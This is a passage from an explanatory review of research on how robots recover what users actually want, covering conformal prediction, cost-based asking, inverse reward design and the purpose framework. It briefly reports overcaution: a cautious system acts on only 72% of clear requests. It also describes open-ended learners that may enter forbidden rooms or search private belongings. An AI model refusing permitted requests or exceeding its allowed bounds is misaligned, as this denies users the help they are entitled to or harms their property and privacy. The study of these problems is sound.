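Under the original lists, the robot went to places it no longer needed to visit once the objects had moved. The software's filter alone shortened those plans by 22% for set outcomes and 10% for people's own outcomes. Choosing between actions and postconditions shortened the users' filtered plans by a further 15% for set outcomes, but did not significantly shorten them for people's own outcomes. In neither group was the extra benefit significant compared with the software's filter alone.

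Shorter plans waste less of the robot's time, but they aren't necessarily closer to what the user wants, because deleting a step the user cares about also makes a plan shorter. Among people who had chosen their own outcomes, 40% restored at least one step that the filter had removed, compared with 18% of those whose outcomes were set for them. Some may have doubted that the robot could work out the step for itself, and others may have wanted the step for its own sake, but these reasons can't be told apart by plan length.

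### The action or only its result?

In its fourth phase, Distill asks users whether they care about an action or only about what it achieves. For example, the step "give the resident the food" has the postcondition "the resident has the food". If the caregiver chooses the postcondition, the robot could ask a nurse who is already going that way to bring the tray. If the caregiver chooses the action, the robot must hand over the food itself, even if this takes longer.

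The main argument for specifying outcomes is that they still apply when the environment changes. The tests with moved objects support this, though mostly because of the filter, which loosens a request by dropping the steps that lead up to a result. Outcomes also let a robot use methods the user doesn't know about.

One argument for specifying actions is that people find it natural, as the higher success rate of step lists in Ayalew and colleagues' study suggests. Sometimes how a task is done also matters in itself. One participant in the Distill study wrote that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". This person expected a robot to make even more mistakes than people do when given vague instructions. Someone who had watched the robot work well for a month might feel differently.

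Other participants had reasons that would apply even if the robot were perfectly reliable. One wanted the patient to get the medication before the staff got their files. Another wanted the robot to give medication to the doctor instead of the patient, to avoid liability. A user can state both as outcomes by specifying the order in the first case and the recipient in the second. Many preferences that seem to be about procedure may be outcomes that the first statement of the goal left out.

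A postcondition can leave out things that matter to users. A caregiver who brings lunch also sees whether the resident looks ill, and the resident may enjoy the visit. The postcondition "The resident has the food" covers neither, and users can choose only postconditions that describe effects a designer has put into the robot's model. Requiring the action might protect the visit by accident, because the robot would have to go to the resident. But a user who cares only that the robot knocks first can't ask for just that, because the postcondition omits the knock and the action includes steps the user doesn't care about.

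Letting people write steps and then loosen them seems a sensible compromise, at least for tasks that a robot will repeat as its surroundings change. Going through five phases would be a lot of work for a simple request, such as fetching a glass of water. Li and Porfirio didn't compare Distill with a tool that starts from outcomes, and their participants never saw a robot carry out a request, though two said they would have liked to see what it would do.

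### Ordinary language

Most people will probably prefer to talk to a household robot, but ordinary language can imply requirements that the speaker doesn't intend. In the Distill study, 77% of the people given two unordered outcomes used words such as "first" or "then" when they described the task, compared with 23% of those who chose their own outcomes. A few may have wanted that order, like the participant who put patients before files. Others may only have been describing one thing after another, and a robot that took every "then" literally would wait needlessly.

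The same word can also call for different actions depending on the object involved. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of "discard", which can mean putting something in the garbage, in the recycling bin or down the sink.

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much people leave unsaid. Fifty students each watched simulations of a robot doing 15 tasks and wrote what they would say to another person to get each task done. Their instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with a single movement and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more.

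Xu and Wu calculated how far each instruction spelled out the separate movements:

δ = J / K,

where K is the number of movements that the task requires and J is the number that the instruction describes separately. If a child has left six toys on the floor, "put all the toys in the box" has δ = 1/6. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average fell from 1.00 to 0.21. The share of necessary actions, objects and destinations that people mentioned at all fell less, from 0.95 to 0.74. But the share that they named directly, so that a listener wouldn't have to look around to work out what they meant, fell from 0.89 to 0.27.

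The form of the instruction depended on the task. For single movements, 82% of instructions described an action. When one rule covered several movements, as in sorting food by colour, 58% described the outcome. So people don't always think in steps. Programming tools may encourage them to, whereas the participants in this study had only a blank text box.

Xu and Wu then gave three robot models differently worded instructions for 120 simulated tasks. When the instructions spelled out each movement, one of the models, π0.5, succeeded in 38.0% of runs with wording that described actions, 33.5% with wording that described outcomes and 22.8% with wording that described only a purpose, such as "I want to clear the table". On tasks with several movements, it succeeded in 23.5% of runs when the instruction listed every movement and 13.1% when one phrase covered them all. People therefore shorten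 their instructions most on the tasks where the robot most needs the detail.

The low score for purposes may be partly due to the test. In one task, the robot had to put a banana in a bowl. Someone who said "I want to clear the table" might be happy to have the banana on a shelf, but the test would count that as a failure. Xu and Wu kept the physical task fixed to compare wordings fairly, so the test accepted only one result even when a request could be met in several ways.

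All three models did better when they received complete instructions one movement at a time. π0-FAST's success rate on tasks with several movements rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. A system could therefore split an ordinary request into separate commands before passing them to the robot. *SHRIMP* (2026) presents a tool that lets users describe a plan in plain language, inspect its steps and try it in simulation. In a user study, the interactive steps made people feel more in control and the system seem more transparent. A caregiver using such a tool would still have to notice that the tray was going to the wrong room.

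### Expectations about manner

A colleague would know the rule about eating in one's room without being told. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, arrange the ways of giving someone a task from explicit to implicit. Symbolic instructions, such as statements in a formal planning language, are the most explicit. Demonstrations come next, since they show what to do but leave the learner to pick up how. Shared expectations are the most implicit, and people rely on them with each other far more than they can with robots.

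These expectations are mostly about how something should be done. Leahy and Siu give the example of asking someone to fetch an object "without waking the baby", which means moving quietly and carefully. Most people who saw a sleeping baby would do that anyway, so the speaker would normally leave the phrase out. A robot would need to be given the instruction or get the same constraint some other way.

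People leave such things unsaid partly because listeners who share their background already know them. Leahy and Siu's list of common expectations includes the maxim of quantity, the conversational rule that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A caregiver who told a colleague not to spill soup on the resident would sound rude. Practice also makes knowledge automatic, so experts describe the basic parts of their work less and less, even when an interviewer asks about them. Leahy and Siu therefore recommend watching people at work as well as interviewing them. They also looked for hidden expectations in research on infants, who are still forming them, and on neurodivergent people, who may not share some of them.

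People also expect others to move efficiently toward a goal. A planner that chooses the shortest plan does this by design, so users need to mention only the detours. But the list also includes expectations that many planners ignore. People expect others to move smoothly and to look at the object they are about to handle, and they take unusual speed as a sign of urgency. A robot that raced down the corridor with a tray might make residents think there was an emergency. The outcome "lunch delivered" doesn't rule this out, and a list of steps probably wouldn't mention speed either.

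Leahy and Siu propose that designers draw up a table of human expectations against parts of the robot, such as its motion planner, and consider each combination. Where a robot has to violate an expectation, designers should warn users and explain why. For example, a robot searching for a lost object may follow a path that looks aimless but is the best way to find it. They believe this would reduce the number of redesigns but have yet to test it. The method should work best for expectations that nearly everyone shares. Designers would still need a care home's staff to tell them its rule about where residents eat.

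## Asking, inferring and correcting: recovering what the user meant

The man would still have his pills if the robot had asked "Shall I leave the pillbox?", if it had guessed that he wanted them left, or if he had been able to correct it after an earlier mistake. Asking, inferring and correcting mostly deal with what users left out, while Distill, the tool that strips unneeded steps from a request, deals with detail that users never meant to require.

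### When to ask

Before a robot can ask a useful question, it has to detect that a request has more than one reasonable meaning. *PARAssist* (2026) describes one simple check, which is to list the objects in the scene in a different order and see whether a language model still chooses the same action. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a more systematic method called KnowNo:

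1. A language model reads the request and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability of being the right choice.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

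The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of examples with known answers. The engineers collect N requests and label the correct action for each. Every example gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action, so a high score means that the model did badly. If ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, the engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

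k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If a new request comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. The score is therefore at most q with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. Whenever the score is at most q, the options the robot keeps include the correct action. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor.

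Suppose that for "clear the table", the model gives 0.55 to removing everything, 0.30 to removing only the dishes, 0.10 to removing the dishes and the crossword, and 0.05 to the rest together. With 99 examples and some invented scores, the tolerated error rate could have these effects:

| Tolerated error | Position of q | Threshold | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70th | 0.40 | Removes everything |
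| 15% | 85th | 0.20 | Asks whether to remove everything or only the dishes |
| 5% | 95th | 0.08 | Asks the same question with a third choice |

To keep his pills, the man has to accept more questions. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the robots often asked for help. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but the language model knew only some of them. With a target success rate of 75%, the arm succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it needed help at least once in 92% of them. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, a mobile robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help 67% of the time. A worse language model leads to more questions for the user, but not more errors. When the researchers tried GPT-3.5 without the robot, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the rate of asking rose to 86%.

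The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses, but in the kitchen it completed only 76% of the tasks. It also assumes that people answer questions correctly. Finally, it is an average over all requests. If requests involving pillboxes make up 2% of the total, a robot with a 15% error allowance could get every one of them wrong and still meet the guarantee.

### Newer ways of deciding

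*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo to robots that may lack the necessary skill. Its system, UPS, samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy and uses a trained network to predict what each would lead to. A vision-language model then compares descriptions of these outcomes with the request. If one outcome fits, the robot acts. If several fit, it asks for clarification. If the only remaining option is "none of the above", it asks a person to guide the arm.

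UPS also has the model list what the user might have in mind before it judges the outcomes. One request was to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten movements led to the right-hand hole, a model that judged only those movements might confidently pick one, but a model that first lists the possibility that the user is left-handed gives some probability to "none of the above". A task with a cup and two bins had only 20 ambiguous trials. In these, a version without calibration or questions raised success by 15 percentage points over the unaided policy, and UPS raised it by another 15.

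A robot can also learn when to ask. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to fetch a particular object after a vague request such as "bring the cup". A language model that could see the right answer rewarded useful questions. The robot succeeded in 89.8% of runs in unfamiliar scenes and 65.2% of runs with unfamiliar kinds of ambiguity, and it asked about 2.5 times as many questions as necessary. When it was rewarded only for finishing the task, it never succeeded. The researchers limited its questions to an object's appearance, location and size, so it could ask whether the cup was red but not whose it was.

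A robot may need to ask questions that only someone who knows the household's history can answer. In a test of *OntoPlan* (2026), a user asked for "the vase Anna gifted me" in "my bedroom". The robot asked whether a vase in the living room was the right one and which of four bedrooms was the user's. It reached the goal when the user replied, but not when it received a fixed automatic reply.

### Putting a price on mistakes

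KnowNo treats all errors alike, but throwing away a crossword is less serious than hiding someone's medicine. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts from a table of costs that the robot's operator can set:

| Robot's response | Clear request | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The system estimates how likely each kind of request is and chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. If a request is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the expected loss is 5(1 − p) for acting and p for asking, so acting is better when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the request is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe, the expected loss is 20(1 − p) for acting and p + 2(1 − p) for asking, so acting is better only when p is above 18/19, or about 95%.

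Derner tested this on written instructions with three small language models, each in two configurations. On household instructions, the system's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the same models chose a response directly and 0.57 when the prompt also stated the costs. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any configuration, and the directly prompted models carried out only one across all six configurations, so most of the reduction in cost came from avoiding other errors.

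The system's caution also led it to act on only 72% of clear household instructions, compared with 92% for direct prompting. Users would have received a question or a refusal in response to the other 28%.

### Too many questions

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, distinguish under-asking, where a robot acts despite being unsure, from over-asking, where it becomes more accurate mainly by asking a lot. They score robots by

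U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every second step scores 0.90 / 1.5 = 0.60. A robot that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70. The second robot would score higher even if its errors involved medicine, because the formula penalises every error equally. He and colleagues acknowledge that it also penalises every question equally. In their simulations, which ran over several days, robots with learned rules for asking often asked more when they were unsure and otherwise relied on what they had already learned.

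The burden of a question also depends on when it comes. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which people working at a computer took longer, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted during a task instead of at natural breaks.

Waiting until the end to ask has a disadvantage too, because people have to remember more. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied objects while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a household robot. In one round the robot asked about the objects as people handled them, in another it asked afterwards, and in a third people chose what to teach it. When the questions came afterwards, people reported more need to recall what they had done, with an average rating of 5.33 out of 7 compared with 3.56. Questions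 during the task seemed somewhat more disruptive, but the evidence for this was weak. Eleven people preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to choose what to teach.

These questions covered who owned a cup and what they used it for, the information the robot lacked when the man asked for tea. The participants, aged 19 to 33, took part in a single session of about an hour. Someone who got such questions every day might tire of them, and one participant already wanted a way to pause them.

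A question also has to be easy to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo determines when to ask but not how to word a question so that it is easy to answer. A man who isn't thinking about his pills might say yes to "Should I clear the table completely?" but probably not to "Should I put your pills away too?"

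### The stated goal as evidence

A robot can also treat a stated goal as evidence about the real one. Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues call this inverse reward design when the stated goal is a reward that an engineer has written. They assume that the engineer chose a reward that worked well in the surroundings they had in mind. The probability that an engineer whose true goal is w writes the reward w̃ is then

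P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β V(w̃; w, M)).

Here M is the environment the engineer had in mind. V measures how well a robot that follows w̃ behaves there, judged by the true goal. The number β is higher for engineers who choose more reliably. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true goal:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w).

In the example of the man's table, suppose the engineer's true goal was either a bare table or one cleared only of dishes, and the robot initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5. The engineer could have written a test for either goal, and the test they wrote was "nothing on the table".

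If the tables in the engineer's test kitchen held only dishes, both tests would have produced the same behaviour. An engineer with either goal would then have been equally likely to write "nothing on the table", so the probabilities stay at 0.5. If the tables also held papers and pillboxes, the tests would have produced different behaviour. Let V be 1 for behaviour that fits the true goal and 0 for behaviour that doesn't, with β = 2. An engineer who wanted a bare table would write "nothing on the table" with probability e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and one who wanted only the dishes removed would write it with probability 0.12. The probability of the bare-table goal therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

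The robot now finds a pillbox on the man's table. Suppose wrongly removing it counts as a loss of 5 and wrongly leaving it as a loss of 1.

| Test kitchen contained | Probability of bare-table goal | Expected cost of removing pillbox | Expected cost of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only dishes | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Dishes, papers and pillboxes | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

The robot should therefore leave the pillbox in one case and remove it in the other, even though the written test is the same. An answer that settled the matter would reduce the expected loss by 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so asking is worthwhile if it bothers the man less than that.

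Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a similar idea in a simulated landscape. The designer had thought about grass and dirt paths but not about lava. The reward gave no evidence about lava, so a cautious robot allowed for the possibility that lava was bad and went around it.

### Assistance games

In inverse reward design, the robot interprets a reward that someone has already written. In an assistance game, the robot keeps learning while the user is present. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The user and the robot act in the same environment and get the same reward, but only the user knows what the reward is. The robot can therefore do better by watching the user, who can help by making their wishes easy to see.

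Suppose the robot gives the bare-table goal a probability of 0.88 and reaches for the pillbox, and the man puts his hand over it. It assumes that he would do this with probability 0.8 if he wanted the box left and 0.05 if he wanted a bare table. The new probability of the bare-table goal is

(0.88 × 0.05) / (0.88 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.8) ≈ 0.31.

The expected cost of removing the box is now about 3.4, so the robot should leave it. The man hasn't said anything or edited a program. A robot with a fixed goal of a bare table would treat his hand as an obstacle.

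### Planning with several possible goals

A robot may have to act while several goals are still possible. In the table-setting project, called planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS), the robot watched 30 demonstrations and assigned probabilities to 25 logical formulas, each a slightly different version of the task (Matheson, 2020, *Showing robots how to do your chores*). The formulas can express order as well as final positions. The designer chooses whether the robot should follow the most likely formula, satisfy as many formulas as possible, satisfy the formulas with the highest total probability, or minimise the risk of failure.

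The choice of criterion can determine whether the man's pillbox stays on the table. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.45 to "everything leaves the table", 0.35 to "the dishes leave and the pillbox stays", and 0.20 to "the dishes leave and the pillbox and crossword stay". If it follows the most likely formula, it removes everything, including the pillbox. Removing only the dishes satisfies the other two formulas, which have a total probability of 0.55, so a robot that maximizes total probability leaves the pillbox where it is.

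In simulation, the PUnS robot made six mistakes in 20,000 attempts. When someone hid a fork, a real robot arm set the rest of the table and added the fork once it appeared. These are good results, but people had demonstrated the task with the same eight objects, so the results don't show how the method would handle a new object.

### When users misjudge the robot

In inverse reward design, a goal is wrong because the designer didn't foresee the robot's surroundings. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider goals that are wrong because users have false beliefs about the robot. Perhaps the man's previous robot could lift only plates and glasses. "Clear the table" would have been a good instruction for that robot, since it would have left the pillbox where it was.

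Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, use Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition. A stated goal G_H is misaligned with the true goal G* if there is some plan π such that

T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊇ G_H but T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊉ G*,

where I_R is the robot's actual starting state, D_R describes what its actions really do, and T gives the state after the plan. In words, the robot could do everything the user asked for without giving the user everything they wanted. One possible plan of this kind is enough, even if the robot never chooses it.

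The method uses the plan that the user expects. In this framework, everything the user wants is true at the end of that plan, though other things may be true there by accident. The man expects the robot to take away the dishes, so he imagines the pillbox and the crossword still on the table afterward. A robot that knew this could compare his imagined result with its own and ask only about the differences. Mechergui and Sreedharan's planner includes such questions in its plan and tries to ask as few as possible.

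Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could find such hidden goals. They generated 500 planning problems in five domains, removed some goals from the robot's version and gave the simulated user false beliefs about the starting state. The models saw both versions and the user's expected plan. In one experiment they had to name all the user's goals straight away, and none of them asked a question. In the other, the researchers told them to ask questions first, and another language model, DeepSeek, answered as the user. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every goal and nothing extra. These are the results for the two models that completed most of the problems, with the same wording of the final request:

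| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks, but made little difference in the other domains. In four of the five domains, Qwen did worse after asking questions. One likely reason is that it more often added goals the user didn't have. It did this in 36% of its answers on average after asking questions, compared with 11% without them. DeepSeek also gave some false replies, and at other times it listed the goals, which made the task easier than intended.

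The study shows that a robot can ask sensible questions and still misuse the answers. Both models are fairly small, and no real users took part, so it doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do with people. The models also started with a written copy of the plan the user expected, which a household robot wouldn't have.

### Correcting a stored skill

Some mistakes become visible only after the robot has made them. In *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills* (Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2021), users can correct a skill by talking to the robot. The robot stores each skill as a readable list of steps, with preconditions, postconditions and conditions that must hold while the skill runs. A user can insert, delete or replace any of these steps or conditions.

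In one demonstration, a robot asked to pass a knife moved it straight ahead and dropped it out of the person's reach. The person told it to replace "move the knife forward" with "move the knife toward me", which immediately changed the stored skill. In another, the person created a skill for showing a knife by describing it as passing the knife without releasing it. To check the software, the researchers compared 450 automatic edits with edits made by hand, and all of them matched.

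How long a correction lasts depends on what it changes. Frasca and colleagues' software first edits a copy of the skill. It keeps the original as well if the inputs, preconditions or effects have changed, but overwrites it if only the steps have changed.

This rule could cause trouble if the man tells the robot to delete the step that moves the pillbox. Only the steps have changed, so the new version replaces the old one and the robot leaves the pillbox on the table from then on. But the postcondition still requires a bare table, so if the robot checks it, the robot will record a failure even though it did what he wanted. If he changes the postcondition too, the robot keeps both versions and needs some way to determine which one "clear the table" refers to.

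Changing a postcondition doesn't always change the goal either. In another demonstration, the robot picked up a knife but wouldn't hand it over, because its program didn't specify that picking up an object leaves the robot holding it. After the user added this postcondition, the robot's pick-up movement stayed the same, but its planner could use the skill properly.

Trained networks are harder to correct. Frasca and colleagues note that changing a few weights may alter other skills. If a user corrects an action while the robot is still learning from a reward, the robot may relearn the old action because it still brings more reward. The correction would last only if the reward changed too.

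Newer systems make corrections last in different ways. In UPS, a spoken clarification replaces the wording of the request for the current task. When a person guides the arm, the system trains a small additional network on the difference between the person's movements and the robot's own. This training raised success in ambiguous trials by 15 percentage points on both real-robot tasks. It improved what the robot could do but didn't change which outcomes the user had asked for. A system by He and colleagues stores users' answers and its own results in a memory that it uses on later days.

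| What the correction changes | What happens the next time |
|---|---|
| The current request | The robot may remove the pillbox again |
| The steps of the skill | The pillbox stays, but the test may report a failure |
| The success test | A table with a pillbox on it counts as cleared |
| A stored fact about the pillbox | Any skill that looks up the fact can leave the pillbox alone |

The man's words may not show which of these he wants. "Leave the pills" could apply to this meal, to every meal or to all medicine in the house. If his daughter says it while visiting, he may not want it to apply after she leaves. A robot could ask how far a correction should extend, though that would mean another question for the user. It should also tell the user what it has stored. One participant in Hu and colleagues' study complained that the robot said it had remembered something without saying what.

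A correction can also change behaviour the user didn't mean to change. Frasca and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to lower its arms after a squat. If a longer exercise uses the same squat but needs the arms to stay up, the correction breaks that exercise. In their online study of 31 people, at least 90% wanted a warning when a change might affect other behaviour. Participants also watched three videos of a robot making a mistake, and 77% to 93% picked the right correction for each from a list. But they only watched videos, so the study doesn't show whether they could correct a robot at home or would notice what else they had changed.

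### What if the robot has the wrong idea of the user?

All inference about goals depends on assumptions about how people behave, and these may be wrong. In the assistance game, the robot learned from the man's hand because it had a reasonable estimate of when he would object. Suppose he is looking out of the window when the robot reaches for the pillbox. The robot still assumes he would stay still with probability 0.95 if he wanted a bare table and 0.2 if he didn't, so it takes his stillness as approval and raises the probability of the bare-table goal from 0.88 to about 0.97. But he would have stayed still in either case, so his stillness is not evidence about his goal, and the probability should have stayed at 0.88.

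More data can make this worse, because the robot will keep treating his inattention as consent. It also can't infer a goal that it has never considered. If none of the goals it considers allows a pillbox to stay on the table, updating their probabilities won't make it leave his pills there.

One reply is that a robot that takes instructions literally also relies on a model of the user, because it assumes that people say exactly what they want. That assumption is often false. This is a good argument against giving up on inference, but it doesn't show that any particular model of the user is safe.

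Another reply is to include the possibility that the model is wrong. KnowNo and UPS do this with their "not listed" and "none of the above" options. A robot could also consider that the man may not have seen what it is doing, which would make his stillness much weaker evidence. Designers would still have to think of such possibilities, or let the user describe a goal in their own words.

Conformal prediction partly avoids the problem because its guarantee doesn't require an accurate model of the user. It uses a sample of labelled requests instead, so the guarantee depends on how well the sample represents the household. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect these examples with its user at home. They needed 400 examples, and labelling them took between an hour and a half and four hours, which many people wouldn't want to do for a new appliance.

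The most convincing reply is that the robot should rely less on inference when a wrong guess could do more harm. If it wrongly guesses that the crossword can go on a shelf, the man can fetch it back. Before it moves his medicine, it should ask, and if he doesn't answer, it should leave the pills where they are. Someone must still have told the robot that medicine matters more than crosswords. This approach also can't help if the man himself is mistaken. He may tell the robot to put the pills away because he has forgotten that his doctor moved the dose to eight, and understanding his request correctly won't reveal the mistake.

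## Turning a user's purpose into the robot's own goals

A robot can start learning before anyone has asked it for anything. In open-ended learning, it sets its own goals, practises reaching them and keeps the skills that result. Asking, inferring and correcting are of little use at this stage because there is no request to question or interpret. The purpose framework, from research groups in Italy, Spain and France, instead gives the robot a general description of what people want from it and leaves it to find the particular goals that fit each place.

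### Why open-ended learning makes the problem harder

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, describe two phases in such a robot's life, which usually overlap in practice. In the intrinsic phase, the robot explores without a task. In the extrinsic phase, it gets tasks drawn at random from all those a user might set in the same surroundings. The best controller is the one with the best average performance in the extrinsic phase:

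θ* = arg max_θ E_{g∼τ} [ E_π R(g) ]

Here θ stands for the controller's adjustable settings, θ* for the best settings, and g for a goal. The distribution τ gives the probability of each possible goal. The robot follows policy π when it pursues g, and R(g) is the total reward it earns.

During the intrinsic phase, the robot doesn't know which goals will come up, so it relies on intrinsic motivations, which are rewards it computes from its own learning. A novelty reward is high when an observation differs from those in the robot's memory, a surprise reward when the robot's predictions are wrong, and a competence reward when the robot is getting better at reaching a goal. None of these depends on what people want. In the man's kitchen, a robot could earn a novelty reward for opening a drawer of private letters, a surprise reward for pushing his glass off the table, and a competence reward for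 getting better at pushing glasses.

This causes few problems in a laboratory, where there is so little to learn that the robot's skills will probably match later requests. In a home, there is almost no limit to what a robot could learn. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that it may spend its time on skills nobody needs, or may search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. In *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning* (2025), Morelli and Santucci report results that support the first concern. They gave a learning agent a bias toward goals that resembled states a user had rewarded. The biased agent collected more of the rewards users cared about than an agent with intrinsic motivations alone, both in a simulated grid world and with a real robot. The advantage was largest where there were many distracting goals.

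Designers can test a table-clearing skill before the robot is sold, but they can't test a skill that it will acquire in someone's home two years later. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) call such things unknowns, as opposed to uncertainties, which designers can estimate from evidence. They add that most robots on the market are built for a specific purpose and need far less autonomy than a robot that acquires new skills after it is sold.

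### Purposes, goals and states

The framework separates what someone wants in general from what would count as getting it in a particular domain. A domain includes both the place and the robot's own body, so the same kitchen is a new domain for a robot with a different arm.

| | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (the same in every domain) | "Fruit sorted into different containers" | A mission learned from the person, or a built-in need |
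| Goal (in one domain) | What the person would see if bananas were in the basket and pineapples in the case | The camera images that the robot counts as that arrangement |
| State-goal (in one domain) | The actual arrangements that fit the person's goal | The actual arrangements that fit the robot's goal |

In another kitchen, the same purpose might mean apples in a pot and pears on a plate. Baldassarre and colleagues originally called robot purposes "desires", but dropped the word when they revised the paper in 2025 under the title *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*.

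A built-in need is a purpose that the designer hardwires into the robot. It may be explicit, such as keeping the battery charged, or implicit in the software, such as a reflex for avoiding obstacles. Designers can also use built-in needs to impose safety rules, make the robot curious, or have it approach users and find out what they want. Curiosity can be a utility proportional to the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the world.

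A mission is a purpose that the robot acquires while it is in use. Most missions come from users, through instructions or demonstrations. The robot can also create missions that help with purposes it already has. For example, a robot that sorts fruit might give itself the mission of keeping a few containers empty.

### The formulas

Suppose the man wants his pills to be where he will find them at eight. The framework describes this in four steps, given here in simplified notation.

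1. **Utility.** The man has an encoding space E_h, which is an abstract space containing only what matters for this purpose. Here it could have just two points, "I'll find them" and "I won't". A utility function U_h: E_h → ℝ gives each point a number, say 1 and 0.
2. **Purpose.** His purpose is the part of that space where the utility isn't zero: P_h = {e ∈ E_h : U_h(e) ≠ 0}. In this case it is the single point "I'll find them".
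3. **Goal.** Let O_h be the set of observations he could make, and let enc_h(o) translate an observation o into a point in his encoding space. His goal in domain d is G_{h,d} = {o ∈ O_h : enc_h(o) ∈ P_h}, which is every view of the kitchen that tells him he'll find his pills.
4. **State-goal.** Let S_d be the set of states of domain d, and let obs_h(s) be what he observes in state s. The state-goal is W_{h,d} = {s ∈ S_d : obs_h(s) ∈ G_{h,d}}, the states that produce such a view.

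The robot has its own encoding space E_c (the c is for "collaborative robot"). Suppose this space contains one number, the distance from the pillbox to the man's chair. An alignment function a translates the robot's points into his. The robot's mission is then

M_c = {e ∈ E_c : a(e) ∈ P_h}, with utility U_c(e) = U_h(a(e)).

If the alignment function a translates every distance under 70 cm as "he'll find them", the mission is to keep the pillbox less than 70 cm from the chair. In the third and fourth steps, the robot uses its own cameras and encoding to turn this mission into its goal and state-goal. A built-in need has no alignment function, and the designer writes the utility directly.

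A human and a robot are aligned when their state-goals are the same set, W_{h,d} = W_{c,d}. Baldassarre and colleagues call this triangular alignment, presumably because the person's goal and the robot's goal are two corners of a triangle and the states of the domain are the third. The robot doesn't need to see or think about pills as the man does, as long as the same states satisfy both their goals.

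For a mission, alignment is guaranteed if

a(enc_c(obs_c(s))) = enc_h(obs_h(s)) for every state s in S_d.

The left side is what the robot observes, encodes and translates into the man's terms, and the right side is what the man observes and encodes for himself. They can differ because the camera misses something, because distance is a poor summary of what matters, or because 70 cm is the wrong cut-off.

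The framework lets observations vary at random, as camera images do, so the fourth step needs a rule for borderline states. A designer might count a state if it produces a suitable observation at least 95% of the time. Utilities can also be negative, for things the person wants to avoid. Because a purpose includes every point with a negative utility, two state-goals could coincide even though the person wants those states and the robot avoids them. Alignment therefore requires the utilities to agree as well.

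### Ten places for a pillbox

Each place where the pillbox could be counts as one state. Suppose the man would accept 10 places, 12 places would satisfy the robot's mission, and 8 places are in both groups.

The robot accepts four places that he would reject. They are all within 70 cm of his chair, but one is the floor behind it and another is the top of a hot radiator. It also rejects two places that he would accept. One is his shirt pocket, where the camera can't see the box, and the other is the table by the front door, which is far from his chair but on a route he walks every evening just before eight.

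| Question | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the robot's accepted places suit him? | 8 / 12 | 67% |
| How many of the places that suit him does the robot accept? | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| How many of the places that either accepts do both accept? | 8 / 14 | 57% |

The percentages are an illustration and not part of the framework. Baldassarre and colleagues define alignment as the two sets being the same, so this robot is simply not aligned.

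How often the robot fails the man depends on where it leaves the box. If it always chooses the kitchen table, it will never use the four bad places. If it chooses evenly among its 12 places, a third of its successes will be failures for him. The percentages also count all errors equally. A robot that accepted all 10 of his places and one other, where a visiting child could reach the pills, would have a much better overlap but might be more dangerous.

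### Four ways to miss the pills

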